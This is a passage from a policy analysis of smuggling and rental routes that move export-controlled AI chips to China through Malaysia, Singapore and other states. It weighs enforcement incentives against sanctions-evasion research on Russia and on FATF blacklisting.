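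Applicants for the Malaysian permit must also attach a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. For an American chip bound for China, that means a licence from BIS. So although Malaysia says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, nobody can get its permit for such a chip without US approval. The list of chips is also largely American, with its main category copied from the US regulations.

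Malaysia justifies the rule differently abroad. Its notification to the WTO (2026) describes it as licensing for "unlisted strategic goods" and cites the WTO's security exceptions and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution on weapons of mass destruction.

In June 2026, customs officers seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. On 15 October they seized another 30 there, worth about $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components. The customs department said a syndicate was using Malaysia as a transit stop to avoid restrictions at the next destination (Associated Press, 2026). The airport's customs director linked the October shipment to a group behind five attempts, including the one in June. Officials have not named the servers' country of origin or their destination.

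The two seizures cost the smugglers a significant amount of money, but they stopped only about 800 chips, assuming each server held the usual eight processors.

### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has no rule of its own on AI chips, but its enforcement under the law against fraud has reached more servers than Malaysia's. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls, but it expects companies to take them into account and will act where there is evidence that someone has broken Singaporean law.

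Prosecutors in Singapore argue that a buyer obtains servers by lying if it tells the maker that a Singapore company will be the end user while planning to send them elsewhere. Under this theory the supplier is the victim, and the charge does not depend on the export rule. Singapore charged four firms with false representation on 1 July 2026 and seized assets worth $56 million (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Preliminary investigations had shown that servers from the American makers Dell and Super Micro went to companies in Singapore, which then exported them to Malaysia. In November the state charged a fifth individual, a company director who faces 41 charges over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). That is nine times as many servers as Malaysian customs seized in 2026, but the Singapore police were tracing servers that had already left.

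Fraud law has gaps that an export permit requirement would not have. If a Singapore reseller truthfully tells the supplier that servers are going to a customer in Malaysia, and the customer later sends them to China, nobody has lied in Singapore, so there may be no offence there. Even where someone did lie, proving it takes evidence of what the supplier was told and where the servers ended up, and most of that evidence is abroad.

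### The Megaspeed case

Singapore ran into this last problem with Megaspeed International, a local cloud company that was once Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rents data-centre space and brings in its own servers. American investigators suspect that chips the group bought went on to China. The company says it complies with US export controls (Reuters, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

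The figures in the Megaspeed case come from journalists, not courts. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the best-known figure for how many may have gone missing. It doesn't establish that the chips went to China, since some could have been in storage or on their way to a site. In 2024 a US official visiting a Malaysian data centre found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to a New York Times report cited in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. That equipment could have been awaiting a delayed installation or shipment elsewhere.

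In November 2026, the technology news site The Information made a far larger allegation, that a network of companies had moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China since 2023. Reuters could not verify this. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* says the report relied on company registration records and people with personal knowledge of the network. The network reportedly included Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and a Shanghai data-centre operator that also bought chips from other sources.

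The 240,000 therefore cannot be a count of chips missing from Megaspeed, which is known to have imported far fewer. The chip types also differ, since The Information described mostly H100s and H200s, while the 50,000 missing chips seem to be mostly from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice.

The reported dollar amounts are just as uncertain. According to Mint's account of The Information's report, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of chips from 2023 to 2025 and another $2 billion went through Speedmatrix. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, attributes the same $4.6 billion in imports to Speedmatrix alone, in a single year. Both could be true, but someone probably attached the figure to the wrong company.

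### What the governments found

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

Singapore's police and customs say that no foreign government asked for the investigation they began in February 2025, and that they learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out its check at Megaspeed. So for about four months, two friendly governments were investigating the same company, and at least one did not know about the other's investigation. The Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed, on the day of the check and impounded her passport.

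The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* gives Singapore's account of the investigation. The companies had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police needed records from the United States and the destination countries to find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the declarations. The American supplier Supermicro gave "limited cooperation". Singapore asked US officials for help at a meeting in July, and the police have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025, with little result. The Americans may have wanted to protect their own criminal case, though they have not said so publicly.

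In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They warned her for providing inaccurate information about her role and returned her passport, and she left the same day. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The police conclusion concerns only what prosecutors could prove against Huang and does not establish where the servers are.

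The case became a scandal in November 2026. American officials suspect Huang of having worked for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage. Malaysia came under sudden pressure to say what it knew, and its account changed within days.

On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry was not investigating Speedmatrix because nobody had presented evidence that it had broken Malaysian law. According to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*, Megaspeed had claimed in December 2025 that inspections by several bodies, including the ministry, had found nothing illegal. On 13 November the ministry said that it had never cleared either company, that its visits had been routine monitoring, and that it was now checking with customs whether chips had left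 the country lawfully. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said the same day that there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving chips out through Malaysia.

These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a ministry can visit a data centre without investigating its tenant. But the first described a government waiting for others to bring it evidence. When chips are smuggled out of a country, there is little evidence of it inside the country unless someone compares the chips that came in with those still there, and Malaysia announced that comparison only after the scandal broke.

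Indonesian police searched premises used by Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) attributes this to one anonymous senior official. The official said that officers found server racks that were apparently still packed, and no AI processors. The official also said that most of the hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. The claim that most of it went to Indonesia is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's catalogue, which placed about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips at Megaspeed's data centres. The empty racks are stronger evidence than the rest of the story because police saw them.

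The United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about two years after opening its investigation. A listing requires only a risk that chips will reach unauthorised users. By early December, no court had found that Megaspeed had sent any chips to China.

### How many chips get through

Undetected smuggling can't be counted, so every total is an estimate built on assumptions. The most detailed one is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100), with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

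One of Epoch AI's two estimates of chip diversion starts from indictments and press reports, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to allow for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that about 25 per cent of diversion comes to light. The result is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

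The other calculation starts in China, where selling controlled chips is not illegal and reporters have talked to the sellers. It multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The final estimate combines the two calculations, giving more weight to the one based on allegations.

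The 25 per cent figure is the least certain number in the model. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. One is Megaspeed, and the other is a scheme in which US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. A verdict in either case could change the estimate considerably.

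Other researchers have reached similar totals. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates support each other less than independent ones would, because ChinaTalk projected its figure from the CNAS one and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for counting sellers.

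If the report of 240,000 chips is right, one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all smugglers in 2024 and 2025 combined. The estimate would not necessarily be too low, because it is already based on the assumption that most diversion went unnoticed. But a company that governments were already investigating would have handled a large part of that unnoticed trade.

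Border seizures are tiny compared with any of these totals. The roughly 800 chips Malaysia stopped in 2026 equal about 0.3 per cent of the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved through all countries in 2025. Epoch AI's figures all exclude the rental route, because the rules at the time generally permitted it.

### What local enforcers have to work with

Export-control laws differ even between neighbours. India has put certain advanced chips, and computers that contain them, on its national export-control list, Outlook India reports. Listed items need an export licence regardless of what the exporter knows. Malaysia's directive covers the chips as unlisted goods, so its application depends largely on what the exporter knew or suspected. Listing is the stronger tool in theory, but it does not detect smuggling by itself. Although C4ADS found India among the transit countries in its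 trade data, the Indian government has confirmed no smuggling case like the Malaysian ones.

Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, writing in Fulcrum, thinks many governments in South-East Asia are constrained by institutional capacity rather than political will. Several regulators, he writes, lack the expertise and resources to trace complex ownership and monitor how fast-growing data centres use their chips. He gives no staff numbers, but the task in Malaysia is large. The trade ministry has 117 approved data-centre projects to notify of the American requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

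Johari, the trade minister, made the same point about capacity more bluntly on 1 December 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked Washington for a list of the importers. Yet the New York Times had used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, and the Financial Times had found billions of dollars of Speedmatrix's imports in a commercial trade database. If those records began as Malaysian customs declarations, the government already had much of the information he requested but had not compiled it.

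That looks more like neglect than refusal or inability. Customs could fix it by giving AI servers their own code on the import form and passing the entries to the trade ministry, which would cost far less than inspecting 117 sites.

Thailand faces a more serious allegation and has less to show in response. Fulcrum reports that in May 2026 US authorities flagged a Bangkok firm with ties to the country's national AI programme for allegedly helping to divert servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies. One of the seven companies blacklisted in November is also in Thailand. The US took both steps, whereas Malaysia has its own permit rule, which Mako calls the quickest response in the region.

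Brazil is the hardest of the five newly licensed countries to judge, because the best-documented seizures and prosecutions are in South-East Asia.

Singapore and Malaysia are now trying to share the work of stopping diversion with Washington in different ways. Singapore wants American officials to do more of the checking. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that the two governments were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This suits Singapore, which refuses to enforce foreign export rules, but does little about servers that Singapore companies buy and send straight to another country.

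Malaysia is asking for information so that its own officials can act. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia has also promised to tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve the blacklisted firms. This is its first step to address the rental route, and it goes further than the Entity List, which restricts what those firms can buy but does not require Malaysian data centres to remove them. Whether it works depends on Washington passing on names quickly, but Singapore has been waiting for records from Supermicro since July 2025.

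## What a jurisdiction earns by leaving the rules unenforced

The amount of business a state gives up by enforcing the rules (G in the inequality) depends heavily on whether it is a host or a transit hub. Malaysia, a host, sells land, electricity and water to data centres for years at a time. Singapore is a transit hub, and its resellers earn a margin on servers that mostly never enter the country.

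### Malaysia's data centres

Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment in 2021. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 per cent of all approved investment in the country, according to The Straits Times. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at RM385.7 billion, or about $93 billion.

For most of that time the government let operators choose their customers. In June 2025 the trade ministry said that data centres could make their own leasing decisions under Malaysian law. Until November 2026 American rules permitted most of the rental trade with China, so Malaysia had little to enforce. By the industry's estimate, that trade takes up about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts, close to the 49 per cent limit that Nvidia sets for its cloud partners. Under the new rule, Malaysia might have to police about 0.7 gigawatts of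 what had been ordinary business.

Most of the investment approved for Malaysian data centres does not stay in the country. *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects the projects to create 4,053 jobs, or one for every RM56 million (about $13 million). Figures in Malaysiakini's *Memanfaatkan limpahan ekonomi dari pusat data* imply that approved investment of all kinds in Johor, the state with the most data centres, came to about a tenth as much per job in 2025. Most of the 4,053 jobs are skilled, and the ministry expects Malaysians to fill 89 per cent of the skilled jobs.

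Operators also import much of their equipment, and foreign owners can take the profits out of the country. *Malaysia's data centre boom*, a Links article by Gandipan Nantha Gopalan of the opposition Socialist Party of Malaysia, cites research by the country's central bank for both points. Gandipan wants the government to publish how much tax data centres pay and how much they receive in incentives and cheap utilities. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the treasury gains overall.

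The same central bank research found that a 50-megawatt data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. At that rate, the capacity serving the Chinese market would use as much electricity as about 300,000 households if it ran at full load. Data centres use about 7 per cent of Malaysia's generating capacity today, and the government projects that they will use about 31 per cent of the electricity supply by 2035.

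Malaysia's economy grew by 6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026) cites central bank data showing that demand from data centres helped drive growth in services. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by a regional economic research office, also finds gains in growth and employment, but questions how much value is added locally.

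### A rough figure for the host

These numbers allow a crude estimate of G for Malaysia. HSBC puts data-centre investment at about 18 per cent of GDP, the highest share in the world, according to Realtid's *Datacenter exploderar i landet*. That is probably the total approved since 2021, or 3.3 per cent of GDP a year. The government requires approved projects to have at least 30 per cent local content, so about 1 per cent of GDP a year would go to Malaysian suppliers. If half of that depends on Chinese customers, G is about 0.5 per cent of GDP.

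The estimate of G depends on the pace of investment. At the rate of approvals in the first half of 2026, G would be about 1.3 per cent, but only one of the 27 approved projects was operating by July 2026. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* reports that a UN agency counted $4 billion of data-centre investment in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2025. That is about a third of the average pace of approvals, and would put G below 0.2 per cent. The invented host in the earlier table, with G at 0.8, is therefore towards the top of the range.

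Even these figures assume that a data hall stays empty once its Chinese customers leave. Operators say demand still exceeds supply, so other customers might take much of the space, perhaps at lower rents. G would then be only the difference between what the Chinese customers pay and what their replacements would pay. An American cloud company can find replacements easily because it can import chips without a licence, but a Malaysian one would find it much harder.

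YTL Power, a utility and Nvidia cloud partner, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November 2026 as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. On 26 November its shares fell another 10.4 per cent in late trading, after news that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers. YTL calls reports that its Johor data centre helped Chinese customers obtain Nvidia chips "completely untrue", according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China*.

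YTL suffered those losses while Malaysia was still mostly abstaining from enforcement and had taken no action against the company, so they should not be counted as the cost of enforcing. Its share price reflected a scandal, a halt in supplies and possible lost rent all at once.

### Singapore's invoices

A jurisdiction earns only a small share of the value of chips that are billed there but shipped elsewhere. Nvidia once billed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, while only about 1 per cent of the chips stayed there. Fortune reported that the transactions in a Singapore fraud case against three men were worth about $390 million. If the reseller in a sale of that size kept a margin of 5 per cent, which is an invented figure, its margin would be $19.5 million, and Singapore's 17 per cent corporate tax would collect at most $3.3 million of that. Banks, accountants and freight agents would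 earn something too, but the sale would not lead anyone to build a power station or sign a twenty-year lease. A reseller that knowingly diverts servers may charge far more than 5 per cent, though it would have good reason to book the extra profit elsewhere.

Singapore could lose its reputation as a safe place to do business. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that the issue for Singapore is less the volume of trade than its standing as a trusted hub. Banks and multinational companies choose Singapore for their Asian headquarters partly because they trust its paperwork. False end-user declarations damage that trust, so Singapore has its own reason to prosecute them.

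A host has a harder choice, because policing its customers can drive them away. Singapore has a smaller version of this problem. Hendrichs expects the November rule to hurt Singapore's traders and system integrators (firms that assemble and ship servers), as well as telecoms companies and research institutes that want to own chips.

### Re-exports to Russia

Nobody has measured the income from chip diversion well. The closest comparison is the trade that grew up around Russia after the European Union, Britain, the United States and others restricted exports to it in 2022. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) studies this trade in Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. The three economists work at or with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which lends in the region. All three countries are in a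 customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks.

A simple count of rising exports to Armenia would prove little, since Armenia might just have been booming. The economists therefore made three comparisons at once, using monthly exports from January 2017 to December 2023. They compared the three neighbours with the rest of the world, the months before sanctions with the months after, and sanctioned products with other products. In simplified notation, for product p, importing country i and month t:

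log(exports) = β × (after sanctions × sanctioned product × neighbour) + a(p,i) + b(p,t) + c(i,t) + error

a(p,i) accounts for a country's usual demand for a product, b(p,t) for worldwide swings in trade in that product, and c(i,t) for anything that changes a country's imports in general. β is the extra rise in sanctioned goods going to Russia's neighbours after accounting for these.

That extra rise was about 25 to 45 per cent for the main types of sanctioned goods. Sanctioned and other goods had followed the same trend before March 2022, and new routes appeared within two to four months. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), an earlier version with data only to the end of 2022, estimated the rise at about 30 per cent.

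Exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbouring countries rose by about $5 billion over the sanctions months of 2022 and 2023. This replaced less than 10 per cent of what Russia had lost in direct trade, but the share was much higher for some products. Laptop exports to the three countries, for example, rose by more than direct laptop exports to Russia fell.

In 2022 the additional trade through small intermediary economies, including goods not under sanctions, was equivalent to 8 to 11 per cent of GDP in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic. Adding the extra imports from China and Türkiye takes the Kyrgyz figure to as much as 90 per cent. These percentages greatly overstate local earnings because they count the full value of the goods. About half of the goods never arrived. Exporters in Europe recorded them as leaving for Central Asia or Armenia, but customs there never recorded their arrival,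 and Chupilkin and colleagues conclude that they disappeared on the way through Russia. A Kyrgyz company that lent its name to such a shipment would have earned a fee, much as a Singapore reseller does. Chupilkin and colleagues still think that the services around this trade contributed sizeably to GDP, and the currencies of these countries did better than most emerging-market currencies in 2022.

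Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, found a similar pattern in military goods. After the war began, countries friendly to Russia were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export such goods to Russia. Studies of earlier sanctions are less consistent, and Chupilkin and colleagues cite several that found no sign of diverted trade. Middlemen may have found the Russian market unusually attractive because so many rich countries stopped selling there at once. The gap between sanctioned and other goods narrowed during 2023 as the EU restricted transit through Russia and the threat of secondary sanctions grew.

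### Who profits from other countries' sanctions

Russia's neighbours were an obvious route around sanctions. In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early analysed 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002 to find out which countries step in more generally. Early distinguishes governments that support a sanctioned country with aid, usually for political reasons, from countries whose companies trade with it for profit. Few governments offer aid because it is expensive. Trade pays for itself, and the factors that made it more profitable were the best predictors of which countries took it up.

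Surprisingly, American allies were far more likely than other countries to undercut American sanctions. Early's explanation is that an alliance gives political cover, because Washington hesitates to punish a state whose cooperation it needs elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates is the main example. It was already Iran's leading channel round American sanctions when it formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994, and its trade on Iran's behalf then accelerated. More than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses operated from Dubai. Traders and companies built up this business themselves, and the government's role was mostly to leave them alone.

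Golub (2020), in *Improving analyses of sanctions busting*, retested the claim about allies. Allies of the United States might trade more with every country, sanctioned or not, so Golub compared the effect of a defence pact on trade in normal times with its effect under sanctions, for 1950 to 2006. The two effects did not differ during the Cold War. After it, for a country that did 1 per cent of its trade with the sanctioned state, a pact with the United States raised that trade by 24 per cent in normal times and by 42 per cent under sanctions.

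Golub also found that after the Cold War relatively weak states traded more than usual with countries under American sanctions, although this result disappeared under a different statistical method. If it holds, small size does not guarantee compliance. Thailand is a formal American ally, while Malaysia and Singapore are not, so the argument about cover applies most directly to Thailand. Singapore's close security ties with Washington may give it some of the same cover.

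### Where the comparison fails

A country that becomes known for diverting advanced AI chips risks its own supply as well as its profits from the diversion, because very few companies sell such chips. When Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping to Malaysia, that was enough to leave independent operators there waiting indefinitely. No maker of car parts could have done that to the Kyrgyz Republic. Thousands of firms around the world make laptops, engine parts and printers, so a buyer refused by one can go to another. Russian importers, for example, replaced most of their lost European goods by buying from China and Türkiye.

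AI servers also need spare parts, software updates and repairs after the sale. A company in China with smuggled servers cannot easily get these from Nvidia, which ought to lower the price it will pay. The effect is limited, since the scale of smuggling that Epoch AI estimates suggests that many buyers manage without Nvidia's support. Support probably matters more for the choice between smuggling and renting. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor gets machines that are under warranty and serviced by the operator, and Malaysia earns rent and electricity sales on them for years.

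The smuggling routes also differ. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore is in a customs union with China, so a smuggler has to get servers past an export check on one side and an import check on the other. Armenia is in a customs union with Russia, and goods bound for Armenia could be unloaded in Russia on the way.

### Who gains and who carries the risk

The research project *Illuminating the role of third-country jurisdictions in sanctions evasion and avoidance (SEA)* provisionally concludes that private companies often drive evasion more than states do, even where political leaders side with the countries imposing the sanctions. In Malaysia, the private gains go to several groups that have little to do with chips.

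Landowners are among those who gain. Wong Weng Yew, who runs the data-centre company Open DC, argues in The Rakyat Post's *Malaysia Has Land, Power And Data Centres. Now Let's Make Money* (2026) that they can lease idle land for the solar farms that power data centres. Large estates can gain more. YTL Power has a joint venture with the plantation company SD Guthrie and Bumi Assets on a site that could hold 4 gigawatts of data centres, according to Tarmizi's *YTL Power berpotensi bangunkan pusat data 4GW* (2026). Power companies sell the electricity, and cloud companies such as Megaspeed earn a margin as intermediaries between the chip seller and the Chinese customer. Officials gain credit for investment, and the investment approvals announced for the first half of 2026 would have been 44 per cent lower without data centres.

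None of these groups has to want chips smuggled. A landowner with a solar lease, or a utility with a new substation, wants data centres to stay full and has no reason to ask who is using them.

The people who carry the risk are often not the ones who benefit. Households and small businesses could end up paying for a power grid that turns out to be too large. By August 2026 data centres had approval for 12.3 gigawatts, while their peak demand in 2030 is forecast to be 8.39 gigawatts. In June 2025 they were using less than half of what they had declared. The Energy Commission has warned of speculative applications, and the government now charges operators for capacity they reserve but don't use, which protects other customers only while the operators can pay.

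Tenants' problems have also made it harder for data centre landlords to raise money. DayOne, a Singapore company, told its lenders in late November that it would end its contract with Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, which leased 18 megawatts from it. According to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, DayOne's plan to list its shares in the United States faces delays, and it must cut every link with the group to win investors back. American banks had already tightened loan terms for another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, after the American investigation of Megaspeed. Banks had a similar effect on trade with Russia's neighbours. Sanctioned goods were less likely to be rerouted there if buyers normally paid with letters of credit, which require banks to check the customer.

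Banks have put on hold about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres, and executives expect delays of up to six months. Local operators who buy servers from Dell or Supermicro are waiting for chips whether or not they have Chinese customers.

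## Punishment of states that tolerate evasion

A government that earns a lot from data centres has to weigh that income against possible US penalties for tolerating evasion. BIS lists several in its November 2026 rule. BIS may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require licences for the advanced chips they buy, or lower their status in the American export-control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them. The list is open-ended, since BIS introduces it with "such as".

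### What each penalty would cost

Import restrictions would do the most damage, because they would fall on exporters who have nothing to do with chips, such as Malaysia's makers of rubber gloves and furniture. They are also the hardest to impose, because BIS cannot put tariffs on a country's goods by itself and the president would have to act under a trade law.

Requiring a licence for chips is much easier, since the Commerce Secretary can add a country to the requirement after consulting one colleague. Moving a country to a worse BIS country group would have broader effects, because the groups determine how BIS treats licence applications and which exceptions exporters can use. The country could then have trouble buying many goods besides chips.

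Blacklisting penalises companies and does little direct harm to the state that hosts them. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, the firms listed in November now need a licence for anything subject to US export rules, and officials will generally refuse it. The host state does, however, lose the business it was protecting by tolerating evasion. In the inequality, blacklisting mostly lowers G, the business a state forgoes by enforcing, because that business disappears whether or not the state enforces.

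The host in the earlier table faced an expected punishment of 0.45 per cent of GDP, which could break down as follows, again with invented figures.

| Penalty | Chance | Loss (% of GDP) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import restrictions | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| Chip licences | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Lower export-control status | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Blacklisted companies | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
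| **Total** | | | **0.45** |

Import restrictions make up nearly half of the threat here, although they are the least likely penalty. If a host came to think the president would never approve them, the total would fall to 0.25.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil already face the licence requirement, so Washington can't threaten them with it. Without that threat, the invented host's total would fall to 0.30. BIS keeps some leverage because reviewers weigh a country's export controls and its cooperation when they decide on individual applications, as Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) confirms. A government will respond to this only if it can see that its conduct affects approvals, and BIS has not said how much either factor counts.

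### Laws passed under pressure

BIS has threatened to label whole countries before. In February 2007 it proposed a new country group for "destinations of diversion concern", whose members would face stricter licensing. It named no members, but American officials had long complained that companies in Dubai were forwarding American goods to Iran, so the United Arab Emirates was an obvious candidate. The UAE adopted an export-control law that August, and BIS never put any country in the group.

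So a proposal that required almost nothing of Washington produced a law, but enforcement came more slowly. The UAE took about two years to set up the committee that would run the licensing, and Iranian businesses in Dubai kept operating. The government acted more firmly in 2010, when it closed about 40 companies suspected of breaking sanctions on Iran. By then the UN Security Council had tightened those sanctions, and the US Congress was about to threaten foreign banks with the loss of their American accounts if they handled certain Iranian business.

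The inequality predicts this pattern for visible laws, since an official in Washington could read the new statute but could not observe what happened inside a Dubai free-trade zone.

Malaysia's case is harder to interpret. In 2003 investigators found centrifuge parts made by a Malaysian company on a ship bound for Libya, which had a secret nuclear weapons programme. A year later the UN Security Council required every state to control exports of this kind, but Malaysia took six more years to legislate. Its lower house passed the Strategic Trade Act in April 2010, about a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak went to Washington for President Obama's nuclear security summit. The timing suggests that Najib wanted something to present there, more in hope of a reward than in fear of a penalty.

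The Malaysian law still mattered long after the summit, because the trade ministry's 2025 permit rule for AI chips is based on it. Even a law that a government passes mainly for show gives later governments a power they can use when they want to.

### Lists that banks enforce

The best evidence that naming countries changes their conduct comes from the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards, inspects countries and publishes lists of those that fall short, but it cannot fine anyone. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) argues that banks and investors punish the listed countries instead. They treat a listing as information about risk, so they check customers from the country more closely, charge them more or stop doing business there. The government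 then changes its laws to get the business back.

Morse tested this by looking at when countries criminalized terrorist financing to FATF's standard. Listed countries did so sooner than others, and the effect was stronger in countries more integrated into world markets. But FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have more left to reform, so part of the difference could reflect their starting point rather than the listing.

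FATF put Thailand, one of the five countries in the November rule, on a public list in February 2012. Thailand passed a law on terrorist financing in early 2013, and FATF removed it from the list that June.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), estimates that capital inflows to countries on FATF's milder "grey" list fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. This does not make a country poorer by the same amount, since much of the money would have been loans to repay. The estimate also depends on how well Kida and Paetzold allowed for other troubles that would have driven investors away anyway.

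Something similar is happening in Malaysia, where Nvidia halted server shipments and banks froze financing before any reported refusal of a licence by BIS under the new rule. Private companies can react within days, without waiting for a finding that the government tolerated evasion. In the inequality, this brings p, the chance of punishment, close to 1 for the part of the loss that markets inflict.

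FATF tells a listed country what to fix and removes it from the list once inspectors have confirmed the changes. A government has a reason to meet a known standard if doing so ends the market reaction. BIS has published no such list of repairs for the five, so Malaysia's government has to guess which changes would be enough.

### Russian trade and the threat to banks

A threat against banks can work without a blacklist of countries. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury cut off foreign banks from the American financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. Banks in Turkey and the UAE soon began delaying or refusing payments from Russia. Reuters reported that Turkey's exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39 per cent lower than a year earlier. In April 2024 the company that processes bank cards in the Kyrgyz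 Republic stopped handling Russia's Mir cards to avoid the risk of secondary sanctions.

The Treasury had barely used the power by then. It sanctioned a Kyrgyz bank, Keremet, in January 2025, more than a year after the order. The threat was enough because a bank that loses access to dollars loses far more than it earns on Russian payments. For example, a bank that gets 1 per cent of its income from Russian business and would lose half its income without dollars should drop the Russian business if it thinks the chance of punishment is above one in fifty. The bank makes this decision itself, so its government does not have to make the calculation or admit that it is enforcing a foreign rule.

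The 39 per cent figure covers one month and all goods, so it doesn't measure the fall in sanctioned trade. Part of the fall came from banks refusing payments for legal goods, because checking each payment cost more than turning the customer away. Traders also looked for smaller banks and new middlemen, as they had after earlier restrictions.

BIS's list of penalties does not mention banks, which may be its biggest omission. A new data centre in Johor needs hundreds of millions of dollars in loans, and its lenders have much more to lose in the United States than they can earn from one project. The Treasury, which has experience penalising banks, is already involved. According to WilmerHale, BIS's announcement describes the November rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

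### Malaysia's promise to align

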